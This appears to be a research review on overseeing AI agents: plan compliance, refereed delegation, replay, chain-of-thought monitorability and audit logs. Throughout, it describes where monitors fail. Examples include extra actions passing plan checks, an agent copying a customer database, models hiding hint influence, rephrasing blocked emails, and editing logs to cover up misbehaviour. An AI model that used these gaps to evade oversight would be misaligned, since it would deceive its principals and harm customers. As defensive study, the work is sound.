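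- Phase coverage is the share of planned phases that appear at least once.
- Order is the share of planned phases whose first appearances are in the right sequence.
- Absence of unplanned phases is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that are either in the plan or in the run.

The score is their geometric mean:

compliance = (phase coverage × order × absence of unplanned phases)^(1/3)

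In one run, the agent tried to reproduce the bug in steps 1 to 4, before looking at the code. It navigated in steps 5 to 7, attempted a patch at step 8 and first validated at step 10. All four phases appear, so phase coverage is 1. The phases, listed in the plan's order, first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing series that doesn't rearrange these numbers is 1, 8, 10, so three of the four phases are in order, which gives 3/4. There are no unplanned phases, so the third factor is 1. The score is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

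The agent scored 0.91, which is close to perfect, even though it worked backwards and failed to fix the bug. This is partly because the cube root turns a 25% loss in one component into a 9% loss overall. An agent that goes straight from navigation to patching, skipping the other two phases, still scores about 0.63.

The phases are also broad enough to conceal what an agent is doing. Reading any file counts as navigation, whether it contains the bug or the company's passwords. Any edit to the application counts as a patch, including one that adds a security hole. A new test counts as validation even if it would pass on broken code. Actions that fit no phase, such as checking which packages are installed, are labeled "General". These apparently don't lower the score for absence of unplanned phases, since all four models in the study scored 1.00 on it once the plan included running the project's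 existing tests. Sending a file to an outside server might therefore not lower an agent's score either.

Liu and colleagues checked the program's labels against 320 actions that two of them labelled by hand. The two agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the program. But the sample included only the first action in each planned phase, so the check is little evidence of how well the program labels other actions. This matters less for their purpose, which was to find out whether agents follow a workflow.

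The study covers 21,120 trajectories of four models in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents, under eight plan settings. The settings were the standard plan, no plan, two plans with a phase removed, two with a phase added, one with the phases reordered, and the standard plan repeated every five steps. None of the models is at today's frontier, so the contrasts between them are more useful than the absolute levels:

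- Devstral-small, a coding model from the French company Mistral, usually followed the phases in order but also ran the project's existing tests, which the plan didn't mention.
- OpenAI's GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones.
- DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did almost nothing outside the plan but often left phases out or changed their order.
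- DeepSeek-R1, from the same company, complied least.

Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely in their successful runs than in their failed ones. GPT-5 mini followed it slightly more closely in its failed runs, though the difference could be chance. The likely reason is that GPT-5 mini followed the plan when the bug was difficult. A principal who treated skipped steps as a warning sign would have flagged many of its easiest and most successful runs.

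Reminding agents of the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, although it raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues think reminders stop agents from drifting into side tasks as error messages and file contents pile up in their context.

Agents generally did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. When the plan left out the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less often and solved fewer problems than they did with no plan. DeepSeek-R1 did worst, but largely because it started producing malformed tool calls, so its result is weak evidence about planning. Good plans could also cause failures. Each model fixed some bugs without a plan that it had failed to fix with the standard one, typically because the plan had led it to write a faulty reproduction test and then keep working on that test without progress. After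 Liu and colleagues excluded problems with inconsistent results across repeated runs, between 4 and 16 such bugs per model remained.

The effect of an added phase depended on its timing. Running the existing tests at the start and end hurt DeepSeek-V3, possibly because long test output early in the run distracted it from the bug. It made little difference to the two models that already ran those tests. Summarizing the changes at the end had almost no effect on three models, but DeepSeek-R1 again failed at tool calls. This suggests that requiring a closing report reduces performance less than requiring an extra task near the beginning.

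When the plan put patching a bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small often reproduced the bug first, which is usually the better order. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat compliance with the plan as a signal about the process and shouldn't try to maximise it.

### Whether agents follow their own plans

An agent might ignore someone else's plan because it has a better one. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested agents on plans they had written themselves. They compared three arrangements, with the same model and the same available actions in each:

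- The agent works one step at a time without a plan.
- The agent first chooses a type of plan and writes it, then works one step at a time with the plan in its context.
- The agent chooses a type of plan, and software runs the task through a control structure built for that type.

The four types were a fixed list of steps, a list the agent revises after each step, a hierarchy of goals and subgoals, and a search that tries several candidate plans and picks the best result. In the second arrangement, a program checked whether the agent had carried out every checkable step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed, averaged over three repetitions.

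| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores (ALFWorld) | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

In most of these settings, an agent that declared a plan was more likely to break from it than to keep to it.

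On the household chores, agents followed 37% to 50% of four- and five-step plans in full, compared with 5% to 21% of six- and seven-step plans. Some decline is expected even if agents are equally faithful at every step, because one missed step fails the whole run. An agent with an 80% chance of following each step will complete 33% of five-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's decline, from 36.7% to 21.4%, is about what a constant chance per step would produce, but Gemma-4-26B's rate fell much more steeply, from 49.6% to 4.8%.

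The percentages in the table are also rough. Oota and colleagues asked two people to judge 100 of the household runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the program's agreement with each person was 0.31 and 0.34, and the two people's agreement with each other was only 0.35. Liu and colleagues found it easy to recognise an action as a test or an edit, but deciding whether a series of actions fulfilled a sentence in a plan requires interpretation.

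When software imposed the structure, it guaranteed the correct order of steps, but not that agents would finish them. On the household chores, agents finished 79% to 85% of the steps in hierarchical plans within their allotted budget, but completed the whole plan in only 30% to 41% of tasks. With fixed lists, they finished 86% to 93% of steps and completed the whole list in 54% to 73% of tasks. Lists that the agent revised along the way reached 100%, probably in part because the agent could adjust the remaining steps to what it found. A perfect adherence score may therefore mean only that the agent kept changing the plan to fit the work.

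Imposing a search structure also improved results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 48% of household chores with a plan in its context and 92% with the search structure. Some of the gain comes from search allowing several attempts at each task, but it still did better than an agent without a plan that was given three attempts.

In the same study, an AI judge's ratings of plans for the household chores had almost no relation to whether the agent succeeded (the correlation never exceeded 0.18). DeepSeek-V4-Flash got some of its highest ratings for plans it carried out in the least successful arrangement. A human expert might judge better, but a plan that reads well is poor evidence that the agent will succeed.

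### What a departure means

Researchers argued about the relation between plans and actions long before language models. In the view that dominated early AI research, a plan controls action much as a program controls a computer. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) trace this view's vocabulary of "executing" plans to a 1960 book by the psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram. A smart planner produces the plan, and a dumb executor performs the listed steps. If something goes wrong, the executor stops and requests a new plan.

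The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, in *Plans and Situated Actions*, a 1985 study from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, compared plans to maps. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see the terrain itself. Similarly, a plan is a sketch that people use as a resource while they respond to their circumstances. Agre and Chapman took a similar position and gave the example of someone heading through the kitchen door to fetch a pen. If there's a pen on a desk just outside the kitchen, a sensible person takes that one.

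Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, defended the older tradition, in which planning and mental representations are central to explaining behaviour. They attributed to the "situated action" school the claim that planning is irrelevant to everyday activity, and disputed it. Suchman's comparison of plans to maps does not imply this claim, since a map is relevant to a traveller.

Which view fits an AI agent depends partly on its harness. In Soteria's strict mode, the plan does control the agent's tool calls, which is why the lookup was blocked. An agent that only has a plan in its context is more like Suchman's traveller. It often departs from the plan, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes because it has lost track. If Suchman is right, the principal cannot tell which by reading the plan alone. The principal also needs to know what the agent encountered along the way.

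This limits how strongly a mismatch between plan and action indicates concealment. Suppose 1% of runs contain an action the agent is concealing, and 90% of those runs depart from the plan. If 75% of ordinary runs also depart, roughly the rate on the household chores, then seeing a departure raises the probability of concealment from 1% to only 1.2%. If only 5% of ordinary runs departed, the probability would rise to about 15%, so most departures would still be innocent. A mismatch is a reason to look at the run, and it is stronger evidence of concealment when honest agents rarely depart from their plans.

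A principal can make innocent departures from a plan rarer by asking for commitments only where they matter. An agent that writes to customers could list whose records it will open and whom it will email, without specifying how it will draft the messages. It could also submit a revised plan before acting on it, with the old version kept on file. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which uses AI judges to assess agents, applies a similar idea by comparing the work with each new plan. It also distinguishes between using a different tool for a planned step and skipping the step. Replacing one search tool with another is usually harmless, but an agent that skips a policy check should explain why.

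Comparing plans with actions works less well for detecting actions the agent adds. The program that Oota and colleagues used ignores extra actions between the planned steps, because agents must be able to deal with surprises. An agent would therefore pass as having followed its plan if it read the right record, copied the rest of the customer database, and then drafted and sent the email as promised.

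## Partial results and written reasoning

An agent can finish a task without following its plan, but later steps depend on partial results such as drafts, test outputs and saved copies of a database. They also depend on the text in which a model works out a difficult answer. An agent that falsifies such material therefore usually spoils its own work. This protection holds only if the next step uses the version the principal saw. An agent could show the account manager one draft of an email and send a different one, unless the harness itself sends the approved text.

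### Checking partial results

A principal can check a partial result by repeating the step that produced it, or by verifying it in a way that takes less work. For example, a bug-fixing agent might hand over a new test that fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. Anyone can run the test in seconds, even if finding the bug took an hour. A summary of fifty customer complaints is harder to check, because only someone who reads the complaints can tell whether the agent left out the worst one.

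Software can do some of the checking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes trained models that judge each step from programs that check whether the step's output has the declared form. If a step should return a list of dates, the program rejects anything else but accepts a list of wrong dates. The paper adds that in agent work, unlike in mathematics, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers estimate its quality from how the task turned out. Waiting for the outcome loses much of the advantage of checking early.

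A draft email, like the finished one, does not show whether the agent also copied the customer database. Saved states show more, because comparing copies of the agent's working folder from before and after a step would reveal an extra file, unless the agent sent it elsewhere and deleted it before the second copy was made.

A principal who can't check everything may inspect a random sample. If a run contains *N* actions, *b* of them bad, and the principal inspects *n*, the chance of picking at least one bad action is

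1 − C(*N* − *b*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* actions from *N*. Take a run of 59 actions and a sample of 10. A single bad action falls into the sample with probability 10/59, or 17%. With three bad actions, the chance that the sample misses all of them is (49/59) × (48/58) × (47/57), about 57%, so the principal finds at least one with probability 43%.

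| Actions inspected, out of 59 | Chance of finding a single bad action | Chance of finding at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 43% |
| 20 | 34% | 72% |
| 30 | 51% | 89% |

These figures assume the inspector can recognise a bad action from that action alone. Sometimes the violation is a combination of permitted actions, as when Zhu and Wang's agent selected an unreviewed version of a program and then directed live traffic to it. The sample then has to contain both actions, which happens only 2.6% of the time with a sample of 10. The principal should also draw the sample after the run, from a list the agent didn't write, since an action missing from the list can't be selected.

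Sampling is more likely to catch a bad action that an agent repeats than one it takes only once. If an agent takes one bad action in every run, inspecting 10 of 59 actions in each of ten runs has an 84% chance of catching it at least once. But if the first run discloses the customer's data, catching the behavior in a later run is too late to prevent that harm.

### Refereed delegation

If two parties carry out the whole task, a third can find an error with far less work than either of them. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) presents a method for a client with a weak computer who rents computing power from several servers. The client is guaranteed to identify the correct answer if at least one server is honest, even without knowing in advance which one.

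Suppose two servers run the same program of 1,024 steps and report different results. They started from the same state, meaning everything the program had stored at that moment, and ended in different ones. So there must be some step that they began in the same state and finished in different states. Each server commits to its states by sending hashes, which it can't later match to anything else. The client then searches by halving:

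1. It compares the two hashes for the state after step 512. If they match, it looks for the disagreement in the second half of the program, and otherwise in the first half.
2. It compares the hashes in the middle of the remaining half, and continues in the same way.
3. After 10 rounds a single step remains, because 1,024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times.
4. The client runs that step itself. At least one server's result will be wrong.

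If the servers' states first differ after step 700, for instance, the client compares the states after steps 512, 768, 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699, and then runs step 700 itself. A program of a million steps would take only 20 rounds. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs.

If both servers make the same mistake, their results match and no search begins. Two copies of one AI model make a poor pair because they are likely to share mistakes. The method also shows only whether a server ran the agreed program correctly. It could expose a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model than the customer paid for, but a model can still leak a file when the server runs it correctly. *Refereed Learning* (2025) uses two competing parties for a different problem, establishing a model's properties when the client can't look inside it, and notes that the existing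 protocols don't directly apply there.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to machine learning, where a single state can take up many gigabytes. When two servers disagree about the result of training a model, the referee finds the training step where they diverged, then the individual operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee computes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Hashing the full state of a model with 8 billion parameters takes around 15 seconds, so the servers save fewer than 100 checkpoints and send all the hashes at once instead of using a halving search. They then repeat the disputed stretch of training with finer checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they redo less than 6% of the training.

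All of this requires honest servers to get identical results. Computers round the numbers they work with, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and different chips add in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote versions of the standard operations that fix the order, which adds around 60% to the computing needed to run or train a model with a billion parameters. Including the second server, the total is less than ten times the computing needed for the original computation. A cryptographic proof that one server computed correctly takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the original computation.

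*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) tolerates the rounding differences instead. It sets limits based on how much the result of each operation normally varies between chips, and only a larger difference can start a dispute. The software added 0.3% to the response time of Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model. In tests, no attack that stayed within these limits changed a model's answer, whereas up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded under limits derived purely from rounding theory. The design mainly suits models whose internal parameters are public, because someone has to rerun the model to notice that anything is wrong.

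### Repeating an agent's run

Most principals rent a model over the internet, and they can't assume that the same request will produce the same response twice. The provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the model's numbers are added, which can change the result. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, in the modes that are supposed to prevent this. Three of four configurations gave identical numbers in every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma 3 4B. The comparisons used the scores a model assigns to each possible next token, so a mismatch doesn't always change the text, but it can when the top scores are close. Qin and colleagues' own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it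 runs more slowly than the standard modes.

Many applications also have the model choose its words partly at random. *AGNT2* (2026) concludes that an auditor who simply reruns such a model can't prove that the original output was wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore records each response of the model and reuses it, so that only the surrounding software runs again. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), such a replay reconstructs a run under four conditions:

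- The task, starting state, code and settings stay the same.
- The software always does the same thing when given the same inputs.
- The record includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run.
- The replay reuses a recorded response only after checking that the request and its place in the sequence match.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of replay from a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again. A live rerun may give a different result because the agent acts differently or because a database has changed since the original run. To check whether the recorded steps lead to the claimed result, a principal therefore needs the replay.

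How well replay works in practice depends on what the principal compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-ran the recorded code from 71 failed runs of an agent in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The printed outputs, database changes and automatic grader's verdict all matched the original in 42 cases, and in 68 when they also reset the random number generator before every interaction. Most of the 29 original mismatches were trivial. In 25 of them, the replay first differed from the record in text about when a login expires, and at least 24 of these still ended with the same database changes and verdict as the original run.

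The other four cases are more worrying, because the outputs and verdicts matched but the databases did not. In another case everything matched, including the database contents. But when Liu and Lu then sent the same password-reset request to two versions of the replay, both printed the same response but stored different data, because their random number generators had been in different states. A failed replay is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and a successful one is evidence only about the items the principal compared.

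### What milestones cost

Dividing work into checkable parts can slow it down. Kim (2025), in *Managing a Project by Splitting it into Pieces*, models a principal who can have a project done in one go or in two parts. The first part is worth nothing by itself, but the principal can verify that the agent finished it. Success comes at random, at a rate λ_D for the whole project and a higher rate λ_S for each part, so the expected durations are

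1/λ_D in one go, and 2/λ_S in two parts.

If a project takes ten days on average and each of its two parts takes five, splitting it adds no time. But if the division makes the work more rigid, so that each part takes six days, splitting adds two days.

In Kim's model the agent would rather be idle, so the principal has to set a deadline, and a finished first part justifies extending it. When splitting the project in two causes little or no delay, the project is best done in one go if its value is low compared with its running costs, and in two parts if its value is high. For values in between, the principal starts with two parts and switches to doing it in one go if the first part isn't finished by an intermediate date, because that is then more likely to succeed in the time left than finishing both parts. If splitting causes a long delay, even moderately valuable projects are better done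 in one go.

An agent can also time a milestone to its own advantage. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* (Wolf, 2018) considers projects that may be impossible, where an early first success is a good sign. An agent who secretly slacks reaches the milestone late, so the principal underestimates the project's promise and offers a larger bonus for completing it. The best contract counters this by rewarding early milestones more generously and replacing an agent who reaches the first one too late.

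An AI agent that earns no wage has no such reason to delay, but extra required steps can still lower its performance, as they did for DeepSeek-V3 in the bug-fixing experiments. Milestones are most useful before steps that take a lot of work to redo. For example, a company might approve the structure of a new database before the agent moves a million records into it, and set no other milestones.

### Rewarding steps or outcomes

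Developers face a similar choice when they train a model: they can reward the final answer or each step towards it. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) distinguished wrong answers from wrong reasoning. Rewarding answers alone was enough to make wrong answers rare and required fewer human ratings, but correct reasoning required feedback on the steps or an approximation of it. Their rule of thumb was to reward outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and steps otherwise.

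Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained models to score solutions to mathematics problems. Models trained on ratings of each step did significantly better than models trained on whether the whole solution was right, at every amount of data from 1 to 200 sample solutions per problem. One reason is that solutions with faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer and pass a check of the final answer. Lightman and colleagues cautioned that their set of problems may exaggerate this weakness.

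Having people rate each step is expensive, so later work generated the ratings automatically or trained AI judges to supply them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained to satisfy such a judge can learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors without reasoning any better. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge without step ratings, rewarding it only for correctly predicting whether a whole solution is right. The judge also gets better at spotting faulty steps. The explanation is that if the verdict depends on the steps, and the judge can't reach it without writing out its reasoning, the writing must contain information about the steps.

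### Reasoning the model has to write down

The same idea underlies the case for reading an agent's *chain of thought*, the text a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, explain why a model can't easily leave out what it must write down to solve a task:

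- Nearly all leading models are transformers, which produce each token by passing information through a series of layers.
- Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To build on a result from a late layer, the model has to write something down and read it back in.
- A long enough chain of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the text at some point.
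- Models learn language from human writing, so by default they use words in ways that people can follow.

For much the same reason, most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. Korbak and colleagues distinguish needing to write out reasoning from merely tending to. Models caught cheating have written phrases such as "Let's hack" where they may not have needed to write anything. A monitor can use such remarks, but their absence is not strong evidence that the model behaved well.

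Korbak and colleagues acknowledge two limits to this argument. The text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning while the rest stays inside the model, and some harmful actions need little reasoning. For example, a current model probably doesn't need written preparation to keep rephrasing a blocked email until it passes the policy check. Extracting a customer database over several weeks without anyone noticing would take more planning.

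In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning that continues after a model has settled on an answer. They cut off the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at various points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways: forcing the model to answer immediately, reading the answer from its internal activity with a small trained classifier called a probe, and asking another model to infer it from the text so far. On exam questions that mostly test recall, the forced answers and the probe were accurate long before the text revealed the answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved more gradually.

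Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between how fast the probe and the reader of the text improved as the reasoning went on. A value near zero means the text kept pace with the model's internal state. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged even on the harder science questions. Within the DeepSeek family, the probes could generally detect the answer earlier in larger models. Fewer tasks will therefore probably require written reasoning as models improve, and the models tested are already well behind the best ones.

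### Whether models mention what influenced them

A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint in this test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

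Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions. The share of influential hints that a model acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this share better than model size did. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a principal who receives just the answer and its explanation would miss most of these acknowledgements.

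The percentages depend heavily on the method. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, well above Anthropic's figure. A DeepSeek model without reasoning training did so 7% of the time. When Young classified the same 10,276 responses in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The tests also use questions that models can often answer without reasoning, and the necessity argument doesn't cover such questions.

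OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) examines the more practical question of how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of the agent's actions. The property may be a step the agent took, an influence on its decision, or an outcome, such as whether it cheated. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites these evaluations among several studies in which monitoring was often substantially better with access to the chain of thought than with prompts or outputs alone.

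To score influence, Guan and colleagues compare how often the model gives a certain answer when a detail is in the prompt (*p*₁) and when it is not (*p*₀). The detail must have influenced at least

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of those answers. The score is the share of chains of thought that present the detail as a reason, divided by *R* and capped at 1. If a detail raises the frequency of an answer from 40% to 50%, for example, it influenced at least a fifth of those answers. If only 5% of the chains of thought mention its influence, the score is 0.25.

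In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) used this score to test the necessity argument. They gave models difficult classification tasks, such as diagnosing thyroid disease from 22 facts about a patient. They selected cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning, to make sure the reasoning wasn't a justification for an answer the model already had. They then removed one fact at a time and sampled up to 2,000 chains of thought for each version of the case.

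For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct thyroid diagnoses, and an entry about a query on thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. These facts almost never appeared as reasons in the chains of thought. To test whether they mattered only at the end, after the necessary reasoning was done, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning written without the fact and inserted the fact just as the model chose its answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so the facts had mostly affected the diagnoses by changing the reasoning.

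A task can thus require written reasoning without requiring the model to write about the matter the principal cares about. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when that matter itself takes long reasoning to work out. They think this is why an earlier experiment at Google DeepMind found almost perfect monitoring. They didn't test such cases themselves, and their models were small, with at most 31 billion parameters, and did harmless tasks. A model could also get a perfect score by calling every fact important. If the pattern holds for agents, written reasoning is better suited to exposing an elaborate fraud than a slight bias, such as a purchasing agent's preference for one supplier.

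### Keeping the reasoning informative

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use an AI judge to rate whether a person could follow a chain of thought and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the same output. Several leading models of the time scored high on difficult tasks. Emmons and colleagues stress that these ratings, which describe ordinary behaviour, don't replace tests with models that try to evade a monitor.

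Such ratings can fall when developers train models to reason more briefly, which saves money. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 120B this way, its average rating on graduate-level science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then rewarded the model for chains of thought that carried information about the output that followed. This reversed 56% of the drop and kept 80% of the reduction in length. Training a model against a monitor can also make its reasoning less informative.

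Anwar and colleagues distinguish cases where the text lacks the information, cases where the information is there but unintelligible, and cases where it is clear but the monitor misjudges it. A principal can address misjudgement with a better monitor or a second reader, but only the developer can change what the model writes, so the principal depends on the developer's tests. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results for their models. One overall score may not be enough. For example, Anwar and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed to.

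## Action logs kept outside the agent's hands

A model can leave things out of its written reasoning, but its tool calls still pass through the harness, which can log each one before running it. The log entry then exists regardless of what the model later writes about the call.

A log recorded by the harness is a different kind of evidence from an account the agent writes. The mistake or motive behind a bad action can also shape the agent's description of it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls this risk "substitution", meaning that the system that acted may also generate the explanation and validation that justify the action. Careful wording can't keep an action out of a harness log; the agent would have to tamper with the log or act by a route that the recording code doesn't cover.

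When a coding agent runs a program it has written, the harness logs a single command, even if the program contacts fifty websites. An agent that can edit any file on its machine may also be able to edit a log stored there. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, warned in an October 2026 entry in its *Updates* that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. METR concludes that the tools for observing them need the protection given to security-critical infrastructure.

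### Where to record an action

Software can record an agent's actions at several points, and each point leaves something out.

| Where the recording happens | What the record shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Between the model and the harness | Every request the model made, including refused ones | Whether the tool ran and what it changed |
| Between the harness and its tools | The call, its arguments, any policy decision and the result | What a program does once the agent has started it |
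| In the operating system or network of the agent's machine | Files opened, programs started, connections made | The purpose of the action and, if the traffic is encrypted, its content |
| In the service that receives the call | The queries or messages that arrived | Blocked attempts, and who was behind a shared account |

The receiving service's log is usually the hardest for the agent to influence, because a different system writes it, often on a different machine. But it would not have included the account manager's blocked draft, which never reached the mail server. Recording at the tool boundary would have captured the draft, the block and the second attempt, so most of the research focuses on that approach.

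### Five conditions for an audit

Chan and colleagues classified measures for making agents visible to their overseers in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). They outlined possible mechanisms but did not build a complete audit system. Nian and colleagues try to define what the resulting record must contain. They start from the verdict an auditor wants to reach after an incident, which names an action, its context, whether it complied with a policy, who was responsible and what protects the evidence. Each part of the verdict leads to a condition:

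- *Action recoverability*: the auditor can reconstruct the actions that matter, such as tool calls, file operations and approvals.
- *Lifecycle coverage*: the record shows the phases of the run, including retries, fallbacks and handoffs between agents.
- *Policy checkability*: software can decide from the record whether the agent complied with a rule.
- *Responsibility attribution*: the auditor can follow an action back through every agent and tool to the person who asked for it.
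- *Evidence integrity*: the auditor can check that nobody has altered the record.

The conditions depend on one another. Nobody can check a policy against an action or phase that the record omits, or draw any conclusion from a record that anyone could have edited. Nian and colleagues argue that all five conditions are necessary and that proposed additions either reduce to one of them or, like privacy, limit how an audit may work. They admit they have no formal proof that the list is complete. The list follows from their choice of verdict, and someone who mainly wants to stop an agent mid-run would need other things from a log, such as speed.

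### Coverage and fidelity

Suppose an agent queries a customer database, and the log notes the time and the name of the tool but saves neither the query's arguments nor the data that came back. The action appears in the log, yet nobody can tell whether the agent looked up one customer or copied all of them. Nian and colleagues separate the two properties with two measures:

coverage = relevant actions with an entry / all relevant actions

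fidelity = the average, over actions with an entry, of (needed details saved / needed details)

The needed details are the fewest that would let a reader reconstruct the action's effect on the outside world. Suppose a run has ten relevant actions (nine file reads and one database query), and each needs four details: tool, time, arguments and result.

| What the log keeps | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
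| Tool and time for all ten actions | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| All details of six actions, nothing about the other four | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| All details of the file reads, only tool and time for the query | 1.0 | 0.95 |

The last log has by far the best scores, but it can't show what the agent took from the database. Averages weight every action equally, so a principal should set separate requirements for the few tools that can do serious damage.

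Nobody can calculate coverage from the log alone, because the denominator includes the actions the log missed. A company can measure it in tests where it knows everything the agent did, or by comparing records from two places. If the database's own log contains 200 queries from the agent's account and the harness log has entries for 190 of them, the harness log covers 95% of those queries. The other ten are worth investigating one by one.

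The measures for phases work similarly. One is the share of phases that the record shows, and the other is the total length of the missing phases, called the *gap burden*. If a record shows nine phases out of ten, the missing one could contain a single step or a thousand. It's also hard to tell a phase that never happened from one that wasn't recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase but regard the measurement as an open problem. This ambiguity matters a lot for hidden actions, because a log without a retry looks the same whether the agent succeeded at once or retried in a harness that doesn't log retries.

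### Rules that a log can't decide

Many companies would want a rule that certain tools, such as one that issues refunds, require prior approval. To check compliance, an auditor needs a log entry for the refund, an entry for the approval, and a way to match them. The auditor can then conclude that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is inconclusive.

Nian and colleagues prove a short proposition about the third result. If a rule depends on a field that is missing from every entry bearing on the rule, the rule is undecidable from the record. They concede that this is "not a deep result", and their proof does little more than apply the definition of decidable. For example, two runs might be identical except that a manager approved the refund in only one of them. If the log's format has no place for approvals, both runs leave the same log. Any procedure that reads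 only the log must give the two runs the same answer, so it can't be right about both.

If a log has no field for approvals, recording more events in the same format doesn't help. A company with 20 rules, eight of which require an approval, can check compliance with at most 12 of them until it adds that field. Adding the field is easy before the events happen, but no later analysis can recover an approval that was never recorded anywhere.

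An auditor can sometimes infer a fact that is missing from the log. If the harness refuses to issue any refund without approval, the refund itself is evidence that someone approved it. This inference is only as reliable as the harness's enforcement of that rule. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a scenario in which a user of a spacecraft control system selects "Reject" and the workflow submits the protected command anyway, even though the interface recorded the decision correctly. The paper therefore tests an approval and a rejection from the same starting state and checks what changed in the systems themselves. A log of approvals should likewise record what happened after each decision as well as the decision itself.

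The proposition covers only *structural* rules, which software can check mechanically. The rule "The agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer" is not structural. The complaint about the account manager's email concerned what the message disclosed, so it might remain undecided even with a perfect log. A human reviewer could use the log to judge the text and see which checks it had passed.

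### Who authorised the action

Developers build traces, the detailed records of a run, mostly to find out why software failed. Shi and DiFranzo point out that such a trace may not show who authorised an action. It can contain every tool call but not the version of the policy that allowed them.

They examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. The table gives the number of documents that clearly showed each function.

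| Function | Documents, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Control of the agent's access to tools | 40 |
| Monitoring traces | 37 |
| Where checkpoints stop the agent | 6 |
| Independence of whoever validates the work | 4 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 |
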